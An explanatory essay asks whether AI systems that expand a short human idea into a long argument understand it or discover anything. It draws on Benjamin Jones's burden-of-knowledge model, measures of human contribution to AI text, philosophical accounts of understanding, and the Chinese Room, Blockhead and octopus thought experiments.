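# Does an AI system that elaborates a human idea understand it, and has it discovered anything?

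## How a short human idea becomes a detailed AI argument, and what is in question

Many people now use large language models, computer programs that produce text, to work out ideas. A user types a claim, a question or a distinction, and the system returns an essay with background, examples, consequences and replies to objections. Some philosophers and scientists take such an essay as a sign that the system understands the idea, while others see a skilled recombination of what people have already written. They disagree in a similar way about whether an AI system can discover anything. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) raise the practical question of what scientific credit can mean once the human part of a piece of research is a prompt, the text that a user gives the system.

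### An illustration

In a hypothetical example, a user types "science slows down because each newcomer has more to learn first" and asks for a full argument. That sentence is the seed idea, the short human claim, question or distinction that the system has to develop. The system returns 2,000 words, which are the elaboration. A reader has to sort its contents to see what the system did.

Some of the text restates the user's sentence or draws immediate conclusions from it. For example, the AI might begin by saying that knowledge accumulates, so training takes longer and scientists have fewer years left for original work.

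Other paragraphs contain background that the system retrieved from its training or a web search. The economist Benjamin Jones had already described the same mechanism in a working paper, *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (2005), which the *Review of Economic Studies* published in January 2009. He argued that innovators have to learn what is already known before they can add to it, and that this takes longer as knowledge grows. If the elaboration leaves his name out, a user who hasn't heard of him can easily mistake a published economic model for the system's insight or their own.

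Consequences can also be derived from the idea. If newcomers have more to learn, they should make their first contribution later in life, specialise more narrowly and need more collaborators. In the version the journal accepted, Jones (2008) checked these expectations against American patents from the last quarter of the twentieth century, and all of them held. The average team grew from 1.73 inventors to 2.33, the age at first invention rose by about 0.66 years per decade, and lone inventors became about 6 per cent less likely to switch fields each decade.

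A fluent elaboration might well go one step further and predict that fields with more to learn have older beginners. This follows from the seed idea just as smoothly, and it is wrong, or very nearly. In 31 of 36 technological categories, Jones found a mean age at first invention of about 29. A step of one standard deviation in the depth of knowledge behind a patent went with a difference of a tenth of a year at most. (He looked only at people who first patented between 25 and 35, which leaves less room for differences, though he reports the same result for other age windows.)

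His explanation needs people to choose their field and avoid fields where a long education does not pay, until expected lifetime incomes are equal across fields. The seed idea does not include this. In his model the cost of an education is (b × D)^ε, where b is the breadth of what a person learns, D is the depth of knowledge in the field and ε is a positive constant. Once incomes are equal, people of the same generation put the same total effort into education whatever their field, so b × D is the same in every field. Someone who enters a field twice as deep therefore learns half the breadth and works with others who cover the rest.

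Last, the elaboration may draw a distinction that the user did not. It might separate the total stock of knowledge from the part a newcomer has to learn, because a better theory can reduce what newcomers need to learn even as the stock grows. This distinction may not be new. Jones makes a similar point when he remarks that a scientific revolution could simplify the knowledge space and lighten the burden, but the remark comes near the end of his paper, so a reader who stopped earlier would miss it.

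### How a language model writes

The software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which one common scheme splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". Each token becomes a list of numbers. Layer after layer, the network adjusts those numbers in light of the other tokens, by a mechanism called attention: if "baseball" appears earlier in the text, the numbers for "bat" may lose whatever they had to do with animals. At the end the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given all the tokens so far, including the prompt:

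P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

The software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A token is about three quarters of a word, so the 2,000-word essay takes about 2,700 rounds.

The probabilities come from training. During pretraining, the network predicts the next token across what may be trillions of words from websites, books and articles, and an algorithm adjusts its numerical weights to reduce its errors. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that the resulting model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers therefore train it further on sample requests with good answers, and on answers that people have ranked, so that it favours the kind of reply people prefer. Some of the polish of an AI essay probably comes from this stage. Developers also train models on problems whose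 answers a program can check, mainly in mathematics and coding. Models with this training write out intermediate steps before they reply, which has improved their results on logic tasks.

Many current systems add a harness, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes as code that wraps around the model. The harness builds prompts, calls tools such as a web search or a program, passes the results back to the model and repeats this until the task is done. An elaboration can therefore cite a paper published after the model's training ended, or include a figure that a program has just computed.

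Next-token prediction is the objective that shaped the system in pretraining, but it does not fully describe what the trained system does, and the later stages of training optimise for other things. Concluding that a program cannot understand anything because it predicts tokens is therefore a mistake, which Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. They also cite evidence that models memorise some passages word for word and produce text found nowhere in their training data. Novel wording rules out simple copying, but it does not show understanding, because a system could produce it by recombining familiar patterns.

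The AI systems in question are more capable than the chatbots of 2023. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of off-the-shelf AI agents (models that use tools in a loop) a statement of scope and no scientific ideas. Within weeks, the agents had produced paper drafts and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira had found no major error in the part they had checked so far. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, reports that several AI systems have produced findings that laboratory work then confirmed, though the full cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis remains "often anecdotal".

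### Where the content comes from

The prompt, the training and the computation at run time each contribute to the text. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) documents this in unusual detail, using 13 development runs in which AI agents chose their own research questions. With the field set to computer science, one run produced 15 candidate questions, none of them about a societal problem. Fujimura then removed the field and added a one-sentence hint about societal problems that open data could help with, and 14 of the next 15 candidates were about topics such as water, disasters, energy and health. The hint apparently caused most of this change, but the comparison was not controlled, since Fujimura also changed other instructions between runs.

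The model itself influenced the content. Two runs of the same model, with almost the same area setting and selection procedure, produced seven matching pairs of candidates, although neither run had access to the other. When Fujimura switched to a different model and kept the area setting the same, the topics stayed societal, but 14 of 15 candidates used Japanese institutions and data, which the previous model had not used at all. Work done during the runs also changed the content. In each of the five final runs, a second model criticised the shortlist, and the agent then changed the comparisons and measurements in the study it had chosen.

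Can one put a number on the human share? Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, tried. Let x be the human input and y the output. The surprisal of the output, I(y) = −log p(y), is large when the model would be unlikely to write that text without a prompt. I(y | x) = −log p(y | x) is the surprisal that remains once the model has the input. The human contribution φ is the part that the input removes, as a fraction of the whole:

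φ = [I(y) − I(y | x)] / I(y)

In an invented example, a text has a surprisal of 5,000 without the user's sentence and 4,750 with it, so its φ is 0.05. Xie and colleagues tested the measure on paper abstracts, news, patents and poems. As it should be, φ was highest when the AI polished a person's finished text, lower when it wrote from a summary, and lowest when it wrote from only a title. Human judges who compared pairs of cases agreed with φ about 96 per cent of the time, but the researchers gave them only pairs whose φ values differed by more than 0.1.

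By this measure, the user who wrote the sentence about newcomers would probably have contributed very little. That seems right for the wording but not for the idea, because φ measures how predictable the input makes the text, and a dozen words can contain the claim on which everything else depends. The remainder isn't the system's own contribution in any interesting sense either, because it combines Jones's model, stock phrasing, chance in the choice of tokens and whatever the system worked out for itself. The system's work counts as amplification if it made the human idea longer, more detailed or more persuasive without supplying its central thought, however small φ is.

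### Three questions

A user impressed by the essay may say that the system "gets it" and has "come up with something". This remark mixes three judgments: whether the essay is accurate, sound and useful; whether the system understands the idea; and who, if anyone, discovered something.

Understanding here means grasping how the parts of a subject depend on one another, and showing it by handling new cases. Theories differ on what else it requires. A system that could explain why deep fields do not have older beginners would show some sign of it. Independent understanding also requires that the system not rely on the author of the seed idea, or on a stored human text, to supply or correct the content, so an explanation copied from Jones would not count. A conceptual discovery means arriving at a new concept, distinction or explanatory connection that proves correct or fruitful, rather than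 a new fact within known concepts.

The answers can differ, as in one case from IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026). The historian Mark Humphries used GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, to look for the author of an unsigned 1808 sketchbook held in a Yale library. The drawings follow a common travel route from Montreal to Fort William, which made the author hard to identify. The system named a French aristocrat, Louis-Guy-Charles-Guillaume de Rohan-Chabot, and found a travel journal of his that a 2014 doctoral dissertation had cited. Humphries confirmed the match from the handwriting and the travel descriptions.

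A check outside the system showed that the output was good. The attribution looks like a discovery, but only of a fact about one book. It involved no new concept, and at least one scholar already knew of the journal. Humphries posed the question and verified the answer, so the system hardly deserves all the credit. The episode is weak evidence about understanding, because the system could have reached that name by reasoning as a historian would or by matching a wide enough range of dates, places and travellers. Claude Fable 5.2, a model from Anthropic, reached the same name without finding the journal.

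Adam, a "robot scientist" of the 2000s, is a clearer example of the gap between discovery and understanding. It formed its own hypotheses about yeast genes, tested them in the laboratory and drew conclusions from the data. Gusev and Bernal Neira credit it with knowledge that no human had supplied. But engineers had built its model of the organism, its assays and its search space in advance, and few people would say that Adam understood yeast. The essay on newcomers in science would be the reverse case if the system turned out to grasp the argument. It would then perhaps have understood the argument without discovering anything, because Jones made the argument first.

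### What a rich elaboration could be evidence of

Generative power is the capacity to produce many new and relevant consequences, examples and distinctions from an idea. It is weaker evidence of understanding in a language model than in a person. A person who can draw a dozen relevant consequences from a claim has usually understood it, but a language model's rich elaboration may have other sources. The idea may itself have many consequences, as when Jones got six findings about inventors and a model of economic growth from two plain observations. Or the literature may be large enough for the system to fill its 2,000 words with what other people derived. On a topic as well studied as this one, someone who read only the essay could not distinguish either case from one in which the system understands the idea.

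Even when an AI system's output is correct, the literature is so large that the result may already be in it. Gusev and Bernal Neira report on a partly automated screening of 700 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, which flagged 212 candidate solutions. Of the 200 that were graded, 63 were correct but only 13 were meaningful, and most of those 13 were rediscoveries.

Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, describes an experiment in which AI agents also produced many studies but relatively little conceptual novelty. Over twelve weeks, 35 laboratories ran 936 agents. People set the topics and budgets, and the agents wrote 936 studies. According to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work*, 20 per cent of the agents' studies introduced a new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 89 per cent of the human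 papers in the comparison. The agents clustered around small models and minor variants of existing benchmarks, which may explain part of the gap.

To separate the possible sources, an experimenter has to change what the system is given. If nobody has written about the seed idea, the system can't take the elaboration from the literature. The experimenter can also use a false or empty idea, which has no fertility to draw on, and if the elaboration is just as rich, richness is not a sign of a good idea. The example of inventors' ages allows a finer test. If a government assigned people to fields, so that nobody could avoid the ones with the longest training, Jones's reason for expecting equal ages would no longer hold. A system that had only his conclusion could not work that out.

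## What theories of understanding ask of a system that elaborates

Someone who has only memorised Jones's finding that inventors in most fields start at about the same age cannot work out what would happen if a government assigned people to fields. Philosophers who study understanding try to say what that person lacks. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* gives a similar example, a student who memorises many facts from a textbook and so knows a lot but seems to understand very little. Some of these philosophers write about understanding a whole subject, others about understanding why something happens, and a few about understanding as a practical skill. Nearly all of them had people in mind, so applying their work to a language model takes some interpretation.

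### Grasping connections

Stuart (2025), in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, counts the epistemologist Jonathan Kvanvig among those who hold that understanding a subject means grasping the relations of dependence that unite it, whether causal, logical, mathematical or explanatory. Someone understands climate change, for example, by grasping how factors such as atmospheric carbon dioxide affect the average temperature. To understand the burden of knowledge on this view, a person would have to grasp how the depth of a field is connected to the breadth of what newcomers learn, how long they train, the size of their teams and the income they can expect.

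An essay can mention all of these without showing that its author has connected them. Language models easily write "therefore" and "as a result", and readers tend to assume that somebody has checked that the conclusion follows.

"Grasping" is also a metaphor. Stephen Grimm, quoted in *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping*, observed in 2006 that a person can assent to any number of claims without grasping them. In *Understanding as Compression*, Wilkenfeld (2019) explains Grimm's idea of grasping as the ability to see how a change in one variable changes another. An examiner can test for that ability. Suppose a better theory halves what newcomers to one field have to learn. If Jones is right, they will use the time they save to learn twice as broadly, so they will start work at about the same age as before and need fewer collaborators. A system that predicts they will start younger has missed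 how breadth depends on depth, even if its essay had a good paragraph on each.

### Hills's six abilities

Alison Hills gives a more detailed answer in *Understanding Why* (2016). In the example, the fact to be explained, p, is "science slows down", and the reason for it, q, is "each newcomer has more to learn first". The symbols p′ and q′ stand for a similar but different fact and reason. On Hills's account, a person who understands why p accepts that p is true and that q is the reason, and can also do six things, at least to some degree.

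| Ability | What the 2,000-word essay shows | A better test |
|---|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation of why p | Little, because the user typed eleven words and no worked explanation | Give the system Jones's derivation with one faulty step and ask if it holds |
| Explain why p in one's own words | Apparent success, though the system may have recombined published accounts | Ask for an explanation that a reader who rejects one premise could follow |
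| Conclude p from q | Apparent success, but the user had already supplied p | Give q alone and ask what follows |
| Conclude p′ from q′ | Nothing, unless the essay takes up a new case | Change one condition and ask what follows |
| Given p, find q | Nothing, because the user supplied q | Give only the slowdown, with the relevant data, and ask for the cause |
| Given p′, find q′ | Nothing, unless the essay takes up a new case | Describe an unfamiliar outcome and ask for the cause |

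A single essay therefore gives some weak evidence about two or three of the six abilities. It is weak because the system could have taken the same sentences from the literature on the burden of knowledge. The abilities that involve p′ and q′ are harder to fake, but testing them requires cases that the examiner has made up, preferably ones in which a familiar conclusion fails.

Suppose a licensing board rules that everyone who enters a certain deep field must master all of it. People still choose their fields freely, but newcomers to this one will be older than newcomers elsewhere. Jones's newcomers deal with a deeper field by learning less of it, and the board has forbidden this, so their training will take longer. The field will probably have to pay more to attract them. A system that has stored "free choice makes starting ages equal" will wrongly predict equal ages. In the earlier case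 of assigned fields, people could not choose where to work, while here they can't specialise. A system that answers both cases correctly, and gives the right reason each time, has shown that it can tell what each assumption does in the argument.

An examiner can test the last ability by reversing the same case. They report that beginners in one field are five years older than elsewhere, list a dozen facts about the country, including the board's rule, and ask for the cause.

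The abilities Hills describes come in degrees, so a single right or wrong answer would not settle much. Her account also requires the person to judge that p is true and that q is the reason, which no exercise of this kind tests. Whether a language model judges anything, or only produces the sentences that someone making a judgment would produce, is a separate dispute.

### Seeing what follows without calculating

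In *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017), the philosopher of science Henk de Regt proposes that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic qualitative consequences without performing exact calculations. He offers this as a sufficient condition, so a theory could be intelligible in some other way. Intelligibility also depends on who is using the theory. In *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (2003), de Regt and Dieks had already argued that whether a theory is intelligible varies with context and can change over time.

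An economist can see from Jones's cost of education, (b × D)^ε, without any numbers, that if people put in the same effort everywhere, a deeper field means narrower training and more collaborators. An examiner can ask a language model for the same inference, but has to turn off its tools first, because otherwise the system could write a program that solves Jones's model and report the result. That result would be little evidence of what the language model itself can see in the formula.

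Wilkenfeld considers a human case, in which a scientist's computer freezes in the middle of a calculation. People will usually still say that she understands the phenomenon, because she knows what kind of result to expect and how to get it. Someone who knows only which button starts the program does not understand much. A user who types a seed idea, receives an essay and can do nothing with it except forward it is in a similar position.

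De Regt's test must be applied carefully when the input is a single sentence. The prediction that beginners will be older in deeper fields follows naturally from the user's sentence but not from Jones's fuller theory, so an examiner needs to know which of the two the system was working with before marking the answer.

A system can also pass this test with a theory that is false. In *Scientific understanding*, de Regt (2015) holds that the crucial condition for understanding is that a theory be intelligible, not that it be true, so even idealised and fictional models can provide understanding. Others are less permissive, and philosophers disagree about whether chemists who believed in phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off, understood combustion. Wilkenfeld's own definition requires accuracy, though he says he could drop that requirement. In an earlier paper, *Muddy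 understanding*, Wilkenfeld (2017) treated accuracy and intelligibility as two separate scales for assessing a person's understanding. That seems the most useful approach for a reader of AI essays, who can then judge separately how well the system handles an idea and whether the idea is right.

### Manipulating a representation

Wilkenfeld has proposed two definitions of his own. The first, in *Understanding as representation manipulability* (Wilkenfeld, 2013), is that to understand something is to have a mental representation of it that one could manipulate in useful ways. A person who understands a proof could correct small mistakes in it or adapt it to a different system of logic. Likewise, a system that understands Jones's argument should be able to replace the assumption of free choice with the licensing board and work out the result.

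He later found a problem with the 2013 definition. Suppose somebody has memorised a proof without understanding it, along with an even longer procedure for repairing it. This person can correct mistakes in the proof, so they seem to meet the definition of understanding. The problem is more pressing for language models than for people, because hardly anyone would memorise such a procedure, but a model trained on trillions of words may have absorbed many corrections and variants of well-known arguments.

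### Why expansion is the wrong test

Wilkenfeld illustrates his second definition with a case from his time in graduate school. To work as fast as possible in an exam, a fellow student memorised an entire proof of soundness, which establishes that a system of logic never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. If he had forgotten even one trivial step, he would have been lost. Wilkenfeld compares him to the man in John Searle's Chinese Room, who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for symbols he can't read. An experienced logician remembers only the rules of the system and the general strategy, and rebuilds the rest of the proof when she needs it.

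On the second definition, understanding is a kind of compression. One person understands a thing better than another, in a given context, to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from an accurate and shorter description. They also need some sense of which information is relevant. To measure the length of a description he borrows a method from statistics called minimum description length. Let H be a hypothesis about the pattern in some data D. The method looks for the hypothesis that makes this sum as small as possible:

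L(H) + L(D | H)

L(H) is the length of the hypothesis, and L(D | H) is the length of what one still has to record about the data given the hypothesis. If a sequence of 1,000 digits alternates between 0 and 1 with three exceptions, H is "it alternates, starting with 0", and what remains to record is a list of the three positions where it doesn't. The hypothesis and the list together are much shorter than the sequence.

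Compression also helps with new cases. Wilkenfeld takes 22 data points that roughly follow a quadratic curve. A polynomial of degree ten could fit them more closely, but only by treating random errors as part of the pattern, so it would do worse on the next point. (He admits that someone who cared about these 22 points and no others would be better off with the complicated curve.)

On this account, expanding an 11-word prompt into 2,000 words does not by itself show understanding, although it may look as if the system has unpacked a small kernel. The kernel that matters is whatever the system already had, and the prompt is not a measure of that. Wilkenfeld's fellow student could also have turned a short exam question into pages of correct proof, because he had stored the pages and could use the question to pick which ones to write down. Similarly, a long essay on the burden of knowledge could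 come from a few principles and a lot of reasoning, or from a very large store of text on economics and little reasoning. The length of the output is also a poor measure, because ten paragraphs may contain no more information than the first.

A compression test would have the system condense material instead of expanding it. An examiner could invent a country whose economy follows four rules, give the system 200 statements about it and ask for the shortest description from which somebody else could recover them. A second system, given only that description, would then answer questions about cases that the 200 statements left out. The score would rise with the number of correct answers and fall with the length of the description. The examiner would also have to ask the second system the same questions without the description, to find out how much it can guess.

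Another version checks whether a system can rebuild a result or has only stored it. The system is told that everyone spends ten units of effort on education, and that effort is b + D instead of Jones's b × D, where b is breadth and D is the depth of a field. It is then asked what happens to breadth when depth rises from 2 to 4. With Jones's product, breadth would fall by half, from 5 to 2.5. With the sum, it falls from 8 to 6. A system that has memorised "twice as deep, half as broad" will halve 8 and answer 4.

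Language models already compress text, and someone who thinks they understand may cite this in reply. A program can use a model's predictions to encode a text of probability p in about −log₂ p bits, so better predictions allow shorter encodings. But this compresses the wording of texts, and Wilkenfeld denies that every shorter encoding is a gain in understanding. A student who memorises a proof with the help of a quick rule for a run of similar symbols saves some effort but understands the proof no better. The model's weights also count towards the total, as part of L(H), and there may be hundreds of billions of them.

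A further difficulty is that Wilkenfeld defines understanding for persons. He uses this to exclude forms of compression that suit a computer but that no human would use. A system of logic with only one connective, for example, has fewer basic parts than the usual ones, but most people find it harder to understand because all they can do is memorise it. It is unclear what form would suit a language model. A model might organise a subject economically but be unable to put that organisation into a short English summary, and the first test would then underrate the model.

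### Skill and responsibility

Michael Stuart is one of the few philosophers in this debate who applies his account to AI directly, and he concludes that no current or near-future algorithm has pragmatic understanding of anything. On his account, an agent pragmatically understands a system if and only if the agent has the skills to manipulate that system robustly and successfully for the agent's goals, and deserves praise for having gained those skills.

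Stuart distinguishes skills from mere abilities, following the philosopher Carlotta Pavese, who holds that people learn skills, master them through practice and use them on purpose. Good eyesight is a mere ability. It helps a person see more detail in an X-ray but not understand it better, whereas a radiologist who has learned to find tumours does understand it better. Stuart thinks other kinds of understanding often depend on skills too, because grasping a scientific explanation requires being able to use its concepts.

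In 2024 Barman and colleagues proposed a benchmark that treats people and AI systems alike. It assesses whether an agent has a sufficiently complete representation of a phenomenon, can generate consistent and empirically adequate explanations, and can draw a broad range of correct inferences about what would happen if things were different. Stuart doubts that behaviour can reveal what an AI system represents, or whether it represents anything. He is more generous on the other two points, and allows that most AI may meet the condition about inferences, depending on how one measures breadth. But he objects that this would be an ability and not a praiseworthy skill, so a system could do well on every case about licensing boards and assigned fields without Stuart having to change his mind.

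His reason is that praise requires responsibility, and responsibility requires awareness of the consequences of one's actions and control over them. He says algorithms are rules, not agents, and the symbols they process have no connection to objects in the world. When AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, outputs a structure, it isn't aware of what a protein is. Stuart acknowledges that whether AI can be responsible is controversial. He follows what he describes as the majority view in the philosophy of AI, that it cannot, and does not try to prove it.

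A defender of AI understanding can therefore reject the majority view, but can also reply without rejecting it. One reply is that praise concerns credit, and a person can grasp something without deserving credit for it. Imagine a woman wakes up from an operation with a complete command of organic chemistry. She explains reactions, predicts new ones and finds mistakes in textbooks. She did nothing to earn this, yet it would be odd to say she doesn't understand chemistry. Stuart himself allows a "deviant" understanding without praise, as when an adult picks up the meaning of a new traffic sign with no effort. He restricts it to easy tasks and skills that have become routine, and still requires skill. But if he allows understanding without praise in some cases, he needs a reason to exclude it in hard ones.

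Stuart also writes that skills cannot be programmed. But nobody programmed a language model to discuss inventors. It acquired that ability from examples and feedback, which is closer to learning than to the way an engineer builds a calculator. This only partly answers Stuart, because the training algorithm adjusted the weights and the model did not decide to practise.

The most direct reply is to drop responsibility from the definition. Stuart considers this in a footnote and objects that calculators, telescopes and particle colliders have abilities far beyond ours, yet nobody credits them with an epistemic achievement. These examples seem weak against the accounts above, because a telescope draws no inferences and a calculator can't identify which of its answers would change if an assumption were false. Hills's list would exclude both without mentioning praise. Stuart also suggests looking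 for analogues of awareness and control that an AI system could have. A simple one would be the ability to predict which questions it will get wrong.

His account is more useful for thinking about the human's understanding. He thinks scientists who learn to use AI systems can come to understand both the tools and what they study with them, and that a laboratory can have an understanding that combines its software's abilities with its members' skills and responsibility. The user with the essay on newcomers could gain understanding in this way, but would have to learn to use the argument, for example to predict the effects of a licensing board.

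### Tests the accounts share, and what they leave open

Despite these disagreements, the accounts support much the same test, which begins by giving the system new cases. Hills explicitly asks for them, de Regt needs them because a theory has consequences beyond textbook examples, and Stuart considers a skill better developed if it survives changes in the environment.

A closely related approach is to ask what would have happened if things had been different, which gives a rough measure of understanding. According to *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding*, a person understands something better, other things being equal, the wider the range of circumstances they can predict and the more precise their predictions are. In science, prediction isn't enough, because a person may predict how something will behave without being able to explain it, so an examiner should ask for the reason as well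 as the answer.

Error detection follows from Hills's first ability and from Wilkenfeld's first definition. The examiner could put the false claim about older beginners into a draft and ask the system to revise it for style, without mentioning errors. The draft should also contain a true claim that looks false, such as the average starting age of about 29 across very different technologies. Otherwise, a system that objects to everything surprising would get full marks. Compression has less general support because it is specifically Wilkenfeld's criterion, though anyone who thinks understanding consists in grasping a few unifying relations should count it in a system's favor if it can state them briefly.

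The accounts disagree about what else understanding requires. Grimm regards it as a kind of knowledge. Hills disagrees, and gives the example of a student who learns from a good book why Napoleon was a great general. Her usually reliable teacher then tells her that he was not one. If she ignores the teacher, she arguably no longer knows why Napoleon was great, because she has good reason to doubt it, but she can still explain it as well as before. A language model that picked up Jones's argument from an unreliable website could therefore understand it on Hills's view, while on Grimm's view the unreliable source might rule that out.

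Hills and Stuart mean different things by control. Hills requires only that a person can produce and adapt explanations when needed, which an examiner can observe. Stuart requires intentional action, which the same answers do not establish. Awareness is even harder to establish because none of these tests can detect it. If grasping an idea requires consciousness, a system could pass them all without understanding the idea.

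## Whether skilled performance can come without comprehension

Several philosophers have described imaginary systems that would pass any test an examiner could set but supposedly understand nothing. If these descriptions make sense, good answers do not guarantee understanding. Whether they also bear on a language model that writes about newcomers in science depends on the premises of the philosophers' arguments.

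### The Chinese Room

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) objected to the claim that programs like those of Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale literally understand stories. These programs answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, such a program would answer no, although the story never says whether he did.

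He imagines that he is locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a set of English rules for matching the symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in more symbols, and he follows the rules and passes symbols back. Unknown to him, he is answering questions about a story, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The man in the room does everything that the program does.
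2. He does not understand Chinese.
3. So running the program is not enough for understanding Chinese.
4. A computer that runs the program has nothing relevant that the man lacks, so it does not understand Chinese either.

Hardly anyone disputes that the man knows no Chinese. According to the systems reply, he is only one part of a larger system, and the whole system, including the rulebook and the scratch paper, understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

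This answer assumes that a person understands anything that a part of them understands, which isn't obvious. A person's immune system can distinguish two viruses that the person has never heard of. Searle also argues that a Chinese "subsystem" in the man's head would know only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". He says the only reason to credit it with more is that its answers are good, and whether good answers show understanding is what's in dispute. This objection is fair, but he has no independent evidence about what the subsystem knows either. The systems reply shows only that the man's ignorance doesn't settle whether the room understands Chinese.

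The scale of the example also makes it hard to judge. Suppose the man works through a language model with 100 billion weights and does one multiplication per second without sleeping. He will need about 3,000 years for each token and more than eight million years for the 2,000-word essay. Few people can picture work on that scale, though they can easily picture a man with a rulebook and feel sure that nothing there understands. The philosopher Daniel Dennett coined the term "intuition pump" for the Chinese Room, partly because he thought it left out most of the complexity that matters.

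The robot reply would put the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols have some connection to things such as hamburgers. Searle responds by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera and some he sends out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before. *Other Bodies, Other Minds* defends a version of the reply that requires a machine to have all our linguistic and robotic capacities, including the capacity to pick out the objects its symbols refer to. It holds that such a machine is immune to Searle's argument, because a man can carry out a program's calculations but can't take the place of the camera. The paper concedes that no test of this kind can guarantee that a machine has a mind.

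The way language models work doesn't refute Searle's argument, though some people think it does. According to Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things*, Searle's rulebook matched shapes to shapes, while a language model places words in a space where distance reflects meaning. In a toy version with one axis for deadliness and one for speed, a rattlesnake might be at (8, 3) and a tiger at (10, 10). This is a real difference from Schank's programs, but the man in Searle's room could do the arithmetic on those coordinates too without learning what a tiger is. A defender of language models still needs the systems reply, although that reply is more plausible here than it was for Schank's programs, because the system contains something that resembles a map of meanings.

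Searle argues that no program is enough by itself to produce understanding, just as a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anything wet. He accepts that machines can think, since he calls the brain a machine, and he allows that Martians with a different chemistry might understand things. But some simulations do produce the real thing. A simulated calculation gives a real sum, and an argument about inventors is valid or invalid regardless of what wrote it. Searle's example stipulates that the answers are good, so it gives no reason to think the essay on newcomers is bad.

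### Blockhead

Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), removes the rules and leaves only memory. He asks the reader to imagine that a large team has written down every conversation that someone could type in an hour and in which one party always replies sensibly. When a user types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. Philosophers call this machine Blockhead. Block aims it at the view that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says:

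1. On this view, anything with the capacity is intelligent.
2. Blockhead has the capacity.
3. Blockhead is not intelligent, because its programmers thought of every reply in advance.
4. So the view is false, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

An obvious objection is that nobody could build it. Suppose a model's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and an exchange lasts for 100 of them, or about 75 words from both sides together. The number of possible exchanges is

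50,000¹⁰⁰ = 5¹⁰⁰ × 10⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷⁰

Block suggests ways to shrink the lookup table, such as storing only one reply to each thing the user might say. If the user types half of the tokens, that leaves 50,000⁵⁰, or about 10²³⁵, entries. He also suggests limiting the conversation to Basic English, which has 850 words. Counting one token per word, the table still needs about 10¹⁴⁶ entries, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

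Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and a single conceivable exception would refute it. The arithmetic therefore doesn't weaken his argument, but it does count strongly against calling a language model a Blockhead. A trillion 16-bit weights hold 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, so no real model could be such a table, even for exchanges of 75 words. It has to use the same weights for a vast number of different inputs, so it must rely on regularities of some kind.

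The regularities a program relies on need not be those of the subject. Block describes a more feasible hybrid, which combines a fairly small store of conversations with tricks like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist of the 1960s. Weizenbaum's program looked for key words, so that "My father is afraid of everybody" might get the reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" It was only about 200 lines long, yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Millière and Buckner describe a modern version of this suspicion, which is that language models interpolate. They would then do well on cases close enough to their training examples and fail unpredictably on others.

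The arithmetic also doesn't rule out that a model has stored one particular argument, such as Jones's. Another of Block's examples fits that case better. A man seems brilliant when he plays two chess grandmasters at once, but he is copying each grandmaster's moves against the other. Block concludes that a performance is misleading evidence of intelligence to the degree that it echoes someone else's. But he says that if engineers gave a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, the intelligence it showed would be its own rather than the engineers'.

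### The octopus

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published their thought experiment in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and, although it has never seen anything on land, learns which messages tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the islanders. Small talk goes well. Then the other islander is attacked by a bear, has only a couple of sticks and asks how to turn them into a weapon, and the octopus has nothing useful to say. The argument behind the story has three premises:

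1. A system trained only on text has access only to the form of language.
2. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside it, such as objects or what a speaker intends to communicate.
3. Form alone does not reveal that relation.

If all three are true, no amount of text can teach a system what words mean.

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reject the second premise. "Perpetual motion machine" means something, although no such thing can exist. A postage stamp could be made of glass or be larger than a house, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. People would still call these things stamps if someone paid for them and attached them to letters to get them delivered. On this account, called conceptual role theory, a word gets its meaning mainly from how its concept relates to others, as the concept of a stamp relates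 to payment, letters and delivery. The octopus lacks part of the concept of a coconut, much as people who did not know that water is H₂O lacked part of the concept of water. Those people still meant something by "water" when they asked for a drink of it.

This reply works better for some seed ideas than for others. The depth of a scientific field isn't something anyone can point at, and most of what an economist knows about it is how it relates to training, breadth and teamwork. A system that got those relations right would be missing less than one that had to find a physical object, such as a coconut.

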